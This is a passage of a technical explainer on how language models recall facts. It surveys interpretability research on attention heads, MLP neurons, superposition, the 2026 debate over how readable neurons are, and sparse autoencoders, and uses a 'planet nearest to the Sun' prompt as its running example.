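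The heads did more than copy the highest-ranked word in the subject's vector. When attention ranked the answer first in GPT-2 XL, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in that vector. Extraction also depended on the earlier stages. In GPT-2 XL, blocking attention to the subject lowered the extraction rate from 68.2% to 30.2%, and blocking attention to all the other words lowered it to 31.5%. Giving the heads an early version of the subject's vector, before the MLPs had finished adding to it, reduced extraction by up to half.

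Attention heads may also store some facts. In 30.2% of the GPT-2 XL cases where attention extracted the answer, the weights of at least one head linked a subject token to that answer. One such head, in layer 37, links "iPod" to "Apple". Searching for stored facts only in the MLPs could miss these links.

### Partial answers that add up

In nearly a third of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the model answered correctly even though no layer's attention output ranked the right answer first. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda offer an explanation in *Summing Up the Facts*. They studied 106 prompts covering ten relations, mainly in Pythia-2.8b, an open-weight model with 2.8 billion weights. They found that several components each raise the score of the right answer along with the scores of many wrong ones, and that the right answer ends up first because all of these components raise its score.

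Their method relies on a head's output being a sum over the positions it reads, which makes it possible to separate what the head takes from the subject from what it takes from the relation. In the notation used earlier, the part of head $h$'s contribution to the scores that comes from position $k$ is

$$\text{scores}_{h,k} = \frac{1}{c}\,W_U\left(A_{jk}\,W_O W_V\,\mathbf{x}_k\right),$$

where $j$ is the last position and $c$ stands for the model's final rescaling. The researchers call a head a subject head if the subject's direct contribution to the right answer is on average more than ten times the relation's, and a relation head if the reverse is true. The rest are mixed heads.

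Subject heads extract much the same attributes whatever the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one still promotes "basketball". Relation heads promote many possible answers to the question, such as countries, and mostly ignore the subject. Mixed heads do both. MLPs at the last position also promote many possible answers without favouring the right one. After leaving out some components that lowered the answer's score, the researchers attributed 18% of that score to subject heads, 24% to relation heads, 27% to mixed heads and 30% to MLPs.

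Each group's importance varies with the relation. The table shows how much the model's loss rose when the researchers removed one group's direct contribution to the scores. The loss is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability, so a higher loss means a worse prediction.

| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
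| is in the country of | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| has the capital city of | 67% | 206% | 91% | 223% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

For "is in the country of", the original loss was 0.51, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 60% for the correct answer. Removing the relation heads would lower it to less than 2%. But for macronutrients, the same removal raised the loss by only 11%, so a pattern found in one relation may not hold for another.

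Here is how the addition could work for the planet prompts, with invented scores. "Proxima" is the start of "Proxima Centauri".

| Source of the contribution | Mercury | Neptune | Proxima | star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sun" | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| "nearest" | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **"Sun" and "nearest"** | **5** | **3** | **4** | **4** |
| "farthest" | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **"Sun" and "farthest"** | **3** | **5** | **1** | **4** |

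On its own, "Sun" would lead the model to answer "star", and "nearest" would lead it to answer "Proxima". Together they produce "Mercury". "Sun" raises the logits of "Mercury" and "Neptune" equally, so the difference between those logits would miss its contribution. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda criticise work on the John and Mary sentences for similarly leaving out how the model determines that the answer should be a name.

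The contributions are less independent in larger models. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, a head that took information only from the relation words promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers blocked information from passing from the name to the relation words, the head promoted the same sports for every player. The head had evidently been picking up information about the player that had already reached the word "sport". The researchers expect larger models to have more sophisticated circuits.

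The mechanisms also work in only one direction, from the subject to the attribute. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda suggest that this helps explain why a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A", though they describe their evidence as indirect. A trace of "The planet nearest to the Sun is" would therefore reveal little about how the model completes "Mercury is the planet nearest to the".

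### Approximating a relation with one matrix

For some relations, a single matrix can approximate everything the model does between the enriched subject and the answer. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, write this as

$$\mathbf{o} \approx \beta\,W_r\,\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}_r .$$

Here $\mathbf{s}$ is the vector at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and $\mathbf{o}$ is the final vector, which the model decodes into the answer. The matrix $W_r$ and the vector $\mathbf{b}_r$ are specific to the relation and the same for every subject. To find $W_r$, the researchers measured how small changes in $\mathbf{s}$ affect $\mathbf{o}$ and averaged the result over eight examples. The constant $\beta$ corrects for $W_r$ tending to underestimate the change in $\mathbf{o}$.

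As a toy example, suppose four numbers in the subject's vector stand for basketball, tennis, the United States and Switzerland. LeBron James would be (1, 0, 1, 0) and Roger Federer (0, 1, 0, 1). The matrix for "plays the sport of" would keep the first two numbers and set the others to zero, while the matrix for "is from the country of" would do the opposite.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mostly on GPT-J, using only facts that the model got right. For 48% of the relations, the approximation matched the model's answer for most subjects. It failed badly for others, most clearly for the relation between a company and its chief executive. GPT-J named the right person for 69 companies, but no linear method matched more than 6% of those answers. Failures were most common when the answers were names of people or companies, perhaps because there are too many possible answers for the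 model to encode linearly in one layer.

The researchers also used the matrix in reverse to calculate how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would output "guitar" instead of "trumpet" as his instrument. They then inserted the edited vector into the run. Such edits worked for many relations, and best where the approximation was accurate. This is better evidence than a probe provides, because it shows that the model uses the direction the matrix identifies.

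For sports, the approximation worked from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then got much worse. This drop did not occur when the answer came immediately after the name, as in "LeBron James basketball". One possible reason is that in later layers, information for predicting the next word displaces facts about the person in the vector at the name. If so, tracing might find the facts about a subject only in a limited range of layers.

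### How the relation selects attention heads

The relation can also change which heads read the subject. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studies questions whose answer depends on a year, and found that changing the relation shifted attention to the subject from some heads to others. Removing what the most relation-sensitive heads took from the subject showed that those heads helped produce the correct answer. The paper also found a direct route, in which MLPs in the upper layers turn the year into a preference for the answer that was right at the time. Like the year, "nearest" and "farthest" change the answer while the subject stays the same, so both routes are worth checking for these words too.

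Some relations depend on more than a few heads. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a relation's range of possible answers predicts both how well probes detect it and how much the signals specific to it concentrate in individual heads. A relation whose answer must be a planet is an extreme case, with only eight possible answers.

Common methods may underestimate how early the relation matters. According to *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first MLP in GPT-2 small responds strongly to the relation, such as whether the prompt says "is a citizen of" or "performs". The study's own method ranked this MLP first out of 24 groups of components, while three standard methods, including zero ablation, ranked it between 9th and 13th. However, the two phrases end in different words, and at the last position an early MLP could just be responding to that difference.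 The two planet prompts would be a harder test because both end in "is".

### Where the facts are stored

The three-stage account describes how facts move through the model, but not how the weights store them. One view is that the weights of MLPs or attention heads act as an associative memory, which links each subject and relation to an attribute. This requires a number of weights proportional to the number of facts.

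In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) propose that the subject's vector itself can contain the answers, so that the MLP only has to select one. In their construction, the vector for the Sun would have a block for each relation. The block for "nearest planet" would contain a code for Mercury, and the block for "farthest planet" a code for Neptune. The relation in the prompt determines which block the MLP lets through. For instance, the MLP could subtract 10 from every number in the other blocks, so that ReLU would turn them all into zeros.

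They prove that for $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, a model with one layer needs vectors of length only

$$d = 6R\log N + 1 .$$

With four relations, 1,024 subjects and a logarithm to base 2, this comes to 6 × 4 × 10 + 1 = 241 numbers. With about a million subjects, it is 481. The MLP also grows only with $R\log N$. However, every subject still needs its own vector, and the researchers note that the total number of parameters is similar. The construction moves most of the storage from the MLP to the table of embeddings.

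Ordinary training on random facts produced vectors with roughly this structure in small models. The researchers then froze a trained model's MLP and gave the subjects new vectors that encoded different facts. The model answered correctly for the new facts. This is strong evidence that the MLP had learned a general way of selecting answers, since an MLP that had memorised the old facts would have kept producing them.

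It is weaker evidence about Llama, because the theorem and the transfer experiment concern small models with artificial subjects and facts. In GPT-2 XL, removing early MLPs eliminated most of the related words at the subject, which suggests that those MLPs supply many of the facts. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that in real models the structure might emerge in intermediate layers, especially for names with several tokens. Both accounts could then be partly right, with early MLPs looking up the facts and later components selecting among them.

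If an MLP stores the fact as an association, tracing "Mercury" should turn up some neurons that matter for Mercury and the Sun but not for unrelated questions. If the MLP is a selector, the neurons that matter most may respond to "nearest planet" in general rather than to Mercury in particular.

### Neurons for whole entities

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, found neurons that seem to identify a subject rather than one fact about it, which distinguishes them from the "knowledge neurons" that other researchers have linked to individual facts. They took 200 well-known entities, including countries, cities and people, and wrote varied prompts about each one, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For every MLP neuron they recorded $z$, the number of standard deviations by which its activation at the end of the name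 differed from its usual value. They ranked the neurons by

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}.$$

A neuron with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2 would score 32, but with a standard deviation of 8 it would score 8. The measure therefore gives higher scores to neurons that respond strongly to an entity whatever the prompt asks about it. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of the entities.

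To test whether these neurons mattered, the researchers multiplied their activations by negative numbers. Multiplying the Barack Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced the model's score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump hardly changed. They found a similarly selective effect for 131 of the 200 entities. However, multiplying by −3 strongly reverses a neuron's effect instead of just removing it, so the result shows that the neuron can disrupt recall, but not that recall fails without it.

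In another test, the researchers replaced the name with "X" and gave that position the average vector for all entities. They then set one neuron to its value for the missing entity. On 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name, the right answer was among its top five choices 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when the researchers used a neuron for the wrong entity or no neuron at all. They chose the strength of the intervention separately for each entity, which may have made the results look better than a fixed strength would.

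The same neuron often responded to misspellings, acronyms and names in other languages, so it probably represents the entity and not just a particular spelling. The evidence was weaker in the six other models, which included the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B.

### What to expect for Mercury

The broad outline should apply to the planet prompt. Early layers probably add information about astronomy and the planets at "Sun", and later attention heads at "is" probably read it from there. Many nodes should make small contributions, and some should also promote wrong planets. It is less certain that early MLPs contribute the most. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early MLPs play a key role in GPT-type models, but that attention matters more than MLPs in Qwen-type models.

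A trace that compares a prompt containing "nearest" with one containing "farthest" could miss the first stage. If the model adds the same information at "Sun" in both prompts, patching the vector there changes nothing, and a neuron that identified the Sun would score near zero, even if the answer depends on that vector and that neuron. Testing this stage requires an ablation or a comparison with a prompt about a different subject.

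Whether "nearest" can make Mercury a more likely answer independently of "Sun" is untested. The additive account works well when each part of the prompt suggests a set of answers, as "Colosseum" and "country" do, but "nearest" suggests no obvious set. The model may need to combine it with "Sun" before it can favour Mercury, in which case the addition in the table above would be wrong. Linear decoding can't test this, because fitting the matrix requires several subjects with the same relation, and "nearest planet" has only one good subject.

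Word order adds another uncertainty. In "The planet nearest to the Sun is", most of the relation comes before the subject. Geva and colleagues checked such prompts separately and found that the subject's information still reached the last position in the same layers. Blocking the relation had a larger effect, spread over more layers, which they attribute to the model's reliance on the first position. But they did not test whether the relation changes what the model adds to the subject. Attention at "Sun" can draw on "nearest", so the model could compute "Mercury" at "Sun" and later copy it to "is".

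Attention knockout could distinguish these possibilities by blocking attention from "Sun" to "nearest" in one run and from "is" to "nearest" in another. The first block should weaken the model's preference for Mercury much more than the second if the model combines the words at "Sun", and less than the second if it combines them at "is". The words "to" and "the" come between "nearest" and "Sun" and could pass the information along, so each test should block those positions too.

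## Tracing the answer to individual neurons

Suppose patching shows that the early MLPs at "Sun" help produce "Mercury". In Llama 3.1 8B, each of those MLPs has 14,336 neurons, and the result doesn't show which of them matter. Researchers have had the most success tracing answers to individual neurons in tasks that follow a general rule, such as grammar. Facts have been harder to trace, and since October 2026 people have argued publicly about how many neurons have a meaning that a person could state.

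### Knowledge neurons

The best-known early attempt is *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021). It studied BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words, such as "Dublin" in "The capital of Ireland is ___". The researchers used integrated gradients, starting from an activation of zero, to score each MLP neuron's effect on the probability of the answer.

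A neuron could score highly because of the wording of one prompt. "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" therefore repeated the calculation for several paraphrases and kept only the neurons that scored highly for most of them, which left about four per fact. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by about 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by about 31%.

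Both figures are relative changes, so a probability of 50% would fall to about 35%, and the right answer could easily still be the most probable. The neurons influence BERT's answer, but it must also depend on something else.

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu, Liu and colleagues questioned whether such neurons hold facts. They applied the same method to grammar, such as the choice between a singular and a plural noun after "these", and found neurons with similar effects. The method therefore does not single out factual knowledge. They also found that edits to a fact often did not carry over to synonyms or to the same fact stated in reverse. They concluded that the neurons hold patterns of word use.

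The reversal test is demanding because models seem to recall facts in only one direction anyway. The grammar result is harder to dismiss. Four neurons that raised the score of "Mercury" after every paraphrase of the planet prompt might represent the planet's position, or they might only reflect that "Mercury" often follows words like "nearest" and "Sun".

### Why a neuron can have several meanings

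A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and the results suggested that most of these neurons were polysemantic. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

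*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation. A model may need more features than it has neurons, and if few of those features are active at the same time, it can let them share. The simplest example has three features and two neurons. The best arrangement gives each feature a direction 120 degrees from the other two:

$$\mathbf{f}_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad \mathbf{f}_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad \mathbf{f}_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

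To find out how active a feature is, a later layer takes the dot product of its direction with the two neurons' activations. The dot product of any two different directions here is −½, so each active feature lowers the reading for the others by half its strength. This is called interference. Suppose the features stand for astronomy, cooking and tennis:

| Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Astronomy reading | Cooking reading | Tennis reading |
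|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Tennis | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Astronomy and cooking | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only one feature is active, a ReLU sets the negative readings to zero and the result is exact. If two are active, both readings fall to half their proper strength, and if all three are active, the readings cancel to zero. Whether sharing is worthwhile therefore depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three features were active in 5% of texts, independently of the others, two or more would be active together in only 0.7% of texts.

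If features share neurons, a list of active neurons would be hard to interpret. An activation of −0.5 in neuron 1 could mean cooking or tennis, and we would need neuron 2's activation to tell which. Setting neuron 1 to zero would damage all three features, so we couldn't tell from this test which one the answer depended on.

However, a network can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. For example, two neurons can represent two features with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The dot product of these directions is zero, so the features don't interfere. Both neurons still respond to both features, because neither direction lines up with a single neuron.

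### Looking up an athlete's sport

In December 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Fact Finding*, a series of posts about its attempt to explain, neuron by neuron, how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. The team chose this task because it expected to find superposition there. Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies the basketball player, so the model has to recognise the combination, and there are far too many such combinations for each to have its own neuron.

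The team used Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model that could do the task well, and 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt began with an example about golf, to show the model what kind of answer to give without favouring one of the three sports. The team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%, because a lower threshold could let in lucky guesses. A model guessing at random among the three sports would be right about a third of the time.

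Working backwards from the answer, the team used path patching to find the components that directly affected the sports' scores. Only a few did. The most important was an attention head in layer 16, which read the last token of the athlete's name. Its weights were enough to build a classifier without any training:

$$\text{sport scores} = W_U^{\text{sports}}\,W_O W_V\,\mathbf{r},$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the residual stream at the end of the name, $W_V$ and $W_O$ belong to the head, and $W_U^{\text{sports}}$ contains the three rows of the unembedding matrix for the sports. When the classifier replaced everything the model did from layer 16 onwards, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.

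The team then applied the same classifier to earlier layers. It was already about 90% accurate by layer 6 and improved little after layer 8. It also worked nearly as well when the prompt contained only the athlete's name, so the model looks up the sport whether or not it is needed to complete the prompt.

The team then examined what happened before layer 6. The first two layers, 0 and 1, mainly collect the tokens of the name at its last position. From layer 2 onwards, the team could replace the output of every attention head with its average and lose little accuracy. The lookup therefore happens in a stack of MLPs at a single position. With both simplifications, the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 gave the right sport for 85% of athletes, and a longer stack reached 94%, compared with 33% for guessing. For two-token names, the input to the stack was roughly the sum of one vector for the first name and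 another for the surname.

It would be hard to ask for a tidier problem. The remaining puzzle was how about 51,000 neurons in five MLPs turn the sum of two vectors into one of three sports. A single neuron can recognise a combination. If "Michael" and "Jordan" each contribute 1 to its input and a constant subtracts 1, then

$$\text{ReLU}(1 + 1 - 1) = 1, \qquad \text{ReLU}(1 + 0 - 1) = 0,$$

and the neuron is active only when both names are present.

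The team tested two simple hypotheses about how the neurons might do this together. In one, many such neurons work side by side, each recognising some set of names and directly adding their attributes. In the other, the first MLPs give each name an arbitrary code that separates it from similar names, and later MLPs use the code to look up the name's attributes. The evidence went against a pure version of either hypothesis. For example, the simplified circuit became more accurate fairly steadily as the team added layers, with no obvious point at which coding ended and lookup began.

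The project stopped there. Its researchers suspected that the lookup might have no simple explanation, because no rule connects an athlete's name to a sport. A model that has memorised arbitrary pairs can use any intermediate steps that produce the right answer, and those steps don't have to mean anything to a person. Researchers can still say where the lookup happens, what goes in and what comes out, which is much more than was known about most facts, but they have not explained it as a series of meaningful neurons.

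### Scoring neurons with RelP

Grammar has more structure than sports trivia, and the best evidence that small circuits of neurons exist is the set of roughly 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for verb agreement. These are fewer than one in 2,000 of Llama 3.1 8B's neurons, even when each neuron is counted at only one token position. Ablating them removed nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, so their completeness, which measures how much of that preference remains after ablation, was close to zero.

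Earlier comparisons had suggested that such circuits would have to be far larger. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to previous work treating each of the 4,096 numbers in the MLP's output as a neuron. They instead used the 14,336 activations inside the MLP, before it combines them. Each activation passes through its own nonlinear function, which favours representing separate things in separate activations. Nothing comparable applies to the individual numbers in the output. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

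The rest of the improvement came from replacing integrated gradients with RelP, the attribution method that needs only one backward pass. The forward pass stays as it is. During the backward pass, RelP treats parts of the calculation as constants, so that the network behaves like a linear one for this particular prompt:

| Step | What the model does | What RelP does in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
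| Rescaling | divides the vector by its size | holds the size constant |
| Swish | calculates $z\,\sigma(z)$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ | holds $\sigma(z)$ constant |
| Attention | averages earlier positions with weights $A_{jk}$ | holds the weights constant |
| Gating | multiplies two factors | halves the gradient to each factor |

The score is otherwise calculated as in attribution patching, with this modified gradient in place of the ordinary one.

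The first neuron in the earlier table of activations illustrates the effect of these rules. It has a gate input of 3, a second input of 2 and an activation of 5.72. Multiplying each input by its ordinary gradient gives the gate input a credit of 6.53 and the second input a credit of 5.72. The total is about 12.2, more than twice the activation. RelP gives each input a credit of 2.86, so the total equals the activation. The same holds at each layer, so the total credit stays the same as it passes back through the network.

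The rule for Swish also helps with saturation. The constant $\sigma(z)$ equals Swish's average slope between zero and $z$, whereas an ordinary gradient uses only the slope at $z$. The saturated neuron from the section on patching had an activation of 3 and a true effect of 4, but attribution patching gave it a score of 0. An analogous rule would use the average slope, 4/3, and give the correct score of 3 × 4/3 = 4.

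However, because RelP holds the attention weights constant, it gives a neuron no credit for changing where an attention head attends. This did little harm on verb agreement. Arora and colleagues used RelP only to choose the neurons and tested the circuits on the original model, so a serious omission would have lowered the circuits' faithfulness. It could be a bigger problem for the planets. "Nearest" might change the answer partly by changing which heads attend to "Sun", and the neurons responsible for that would be missing from the list.

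The count of 200 neurons also covers only the MLPs' part of the mechanism. In this test, the researchers ablated only MLP neurons and left every attention head working, but attention heads have to carry the information that "parents" is plural to the position where the model predicts the verb. When the researchers scored neurons without a contrast prompt, neurons did as well as learned features, the alternative units that later methods use. This is encouraging because many questions have no natural contrast.

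### From Dallas to Austin

The Dallas question is closer to the planet prompt because it depends on facts. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can go from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. When Arora and colleagues traced this question with RelP, five of their six groups of neurons could change Llama's top prediction. This is good evidence that small sets of neurons can represent steps such as "Texas".

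The six groups contain only 23 of the trace's 257 neurons, or 9%, so most of the trace is still unexplained. The researchers also picked the groups by hand, and anyone who knows the steps from Dallas to Austin will tend to notice neurons that fit them. Steering helps guard against this because it can show that a group that looks right has no effect, as it did with the "state" group. The steering result doesn't show why that group had no effect. Other neurons may do the same job, the model may not need an explicit idea of a state to get from Dallas to Texas, or the label may be wrong.

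Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are still too large to read easily. RelP can also score the connection between two neurons, and 257 neurons form 32,896 pairs. Even if only 1% of these connections mattered, a reader would have to follow more than 300 for one short question.

Arithmetic seems to fall between grammar and facts. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites work that identified small sets of neurons for arithmetic shortcuts, such as detecting whether a number lies within a certain range. Such a neuron is useful for many sums, and one can guess its function from the sums that activate it. The pairing of Mercury with "nearest to the Sun" is useful for only one fact, so there is less reason to expect a neuron with such a recognisable function.

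### Are most neurons readable after all?

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an American interpretability company, argued that the field had misjudged neurons. He had helped create the view he was criticizing. In 2020, he and other researchers described a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He later started the OpenAI project that produced the 1.7% figure.

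Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now says that the image neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's face and a car seen from the front share. An explanation like this can be tested on new images, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and foxes' faces, and that rounded shapes push its activation the other way. Cammarata adds that the best-known circuit put forward as evidence of superposition was also misread. In that circuit, a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons, but no later neuron read the combination back out.

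He proposes that neurons acquire extra meanings through what he calls recursive generalisation, rather than through superposition. During training, a neuron that detects one thing starts to detect related things, and then things related to those. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron detected an arbitrary mixture of things.

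Poor tools can also make a neuron's uses seem unrelated. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that appeared to have several unrelated uses, most of which turned out to be cases where the next word was "boat". The tool had analyzed only the preceding text, so it did not reveal this connection.

His figures for language models come from preliminary audits. Each neuron has a positive and a negative pole, one for each sign of its activation. In Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he judged about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL to have one main meaning.

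The 1.7% and the newer figures of 70% and 90% measure different things, so they don't show a rise. The blogger thezvi makes this point about the language-model figures in *I Can See Everything*. The 1.7% was the share of neurons whose activations GPT-4's short explanations could predict reasonably well. The new figures are judgements about whether a neuron's uses belong together, which is an easier test to meet. Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately also raises the new figures. The Llama neuron that responds to English plural subjects when negative and to Spanish and Portuguese verbs when positive would count as two poles with one use each.

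Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the share of neurons with a single meaning depends on how you treat weak activations and what you count as a single thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to people associated with him, and whether that is one meaning or several is partly a matter of taste.

Neel Nanda thinks the essay's standard for saying a neuron has one meaning is too low. IBTimes UK quotes him calling it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" and reports that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The disagreement is partly about words, since both sides can accept that a neuron responds to "iy" and "do it yourself" but disagree over whether to call that one meaning. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on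 30 October to clarify that the V-shape neuron still detects cats and cars.

When tracing an answer, knowing what a neuron is doing in the current sentence matters more than knowing the history of its meanings. Even an accurate label may not show what the neuron is doing. The label "V shape", for example, doesn't distinguish a cat from a car. A neuron labelled "the solar system" might be active in both planet prompts, so its activity wouldn't show which planet the model will name.

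Nanda's other concern, Hindustan Times reports, is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but find it very hard to guarantee that they haven't missed anything, especially when neurons act in combination. The size of the networks adds to the problem. If Cammarata's estimate for Qwen also held for Llama 3.1 8B, between 18,000 and 37,000 of its 917,504 poles would still be unexplained.

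### Goodfire's follow-up tests

Less than a month later, Goodfire published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP neurons. When they set the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero in each forward pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

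That is much more than the 52% that Szatkowski and colleagues could remove from the base version of Llama, but the models and tests differed. Even if Llama worked with only the most strongly activated 7.8% of its neurons, about 36,000 would remain active at each position, so selecting neurons by activation strength narrows the search considerably but still leaves many candidates.

To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later components used its output. They then grouped the cases in which these connections were similar and called each group a mode. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. This method is better than judging from a list of texts whether a neuron's uses seem related, because it tests whether the network processes those uses similarly. The researchers concede that some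 neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways. A second model, given only the description, predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The model also estimated the neuron's activation at each token. When the neuron was strongly active, using these estimates in place of the real activations undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Finally, new texts written from the descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

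The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the comparison was with random text. A description such as "planets" would easily separate a passage about astronomy from one about cooking. A trace has to explain how the neuron's activation differs between the "nearest" and "farthest" prompts, which would be harder to predict. The 73% figure is more relevant because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* similarly found that the strongest neuron activations account for most of the model's computation and are about as easy to interpret as learned features.

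Neurons can be fairly clean even if the network uses superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects to find it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. Llama's 458,752 neurons all add to the same 4,096 numbers in the residual stream, or 112 neurons per number, so their output vectors have to overlap. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons as well would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the superposition saved.

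This wouldn't limit a model to one fact per neuron. Ten neurons that are each on or off have 1,024 combinations, and different facts can use different combinations. But it would mean that a fact such as Mercury's position could be spread over many neurons, even if each had one clear meaning.

### What a neuron adds to the answer

Most of this argument concerns what activates a neuron, but Shone and Dunlap (2026) study what it contributes in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Because a neuron's output vector is fixed, its effect can be more consistent than the texts that activate it. They interpreted the output vectors with the Jacobian lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

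One example is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B. It raises the score of "John" in a question about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic judging by the inputs that activate it, and an automatically generated description of those inputs doesn't mention "John". Its effect on the output is simple, although it raises the score of "John" only when its activation is negative.

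Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were still spread across neurons, and making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This result is more hopeful than the one in *Fact Finding*, but it answers an easier question. Knowing that the neurons behind an answer represent related concepts doesn't explain how the model combined them to pick the right answer.

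The "John" neuron also bears out part of what Niu and colleagues said about knowledge neurons. It helps to produce two correct answers, and it contains neither fact. A trace of the planet prompt could easily turn up a similar neuron for "Mercury", and a few extra prompts would help to identify it:

| Prompt with the answer "Mercury" | What it shares with the original prompt |
|---|---|
| The planet closest to the Sun is | the fact |
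| The smallest planet in the solar system is | the planet, but not the fact |
| The Roman messenger of the gods is | only the word |

A neuron that raises "Mercury" in all of these prompts probably represents the word. If it contributes to the first two but not the third, it more likely represents the planet. Only a neuron that contributes to the first and not the others could represent the fact itself, and the work on athletes suggests that there may be no such neuron.

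## Tracing the answer through learned features

If no single neuron represents Mercury's place in the solar system, a trace can use learned features as its nodes instead. Several research groups train a second, simpler network to rewrite a language model's activations as a short list of features, each ideally representing one concept. A trace through features such as "Texas" or "say a capital" is far easier to follow than one through thousands of neurons. But it describes the second network, so researchers still have to show that the language model works the same way.

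### Sparse autoencoders

The simplest of these networks is the sparse autoencoder. It takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, such as the residual stream at "is" after layer 15, and tries to rebuild it from as few features as possible:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} .$$

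The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per feature and determines how active each feature is. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column per feature, which is the direction that the feature adds to the copy $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. There are usually many more features than numbers in $\mathbf{x}$, but only a small fraction of them are active at once. Training adjusts both matrices to reduce

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

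The first term is the error in the copy. The second is a charge for active features, and $\lambda$ sets the price. A higher price produces a shorter list of features and a worse copy. (Developers also limit the length of the decoder's columns. Otherwise the network could avoid the charge by making the activations tiny and the columns long.)

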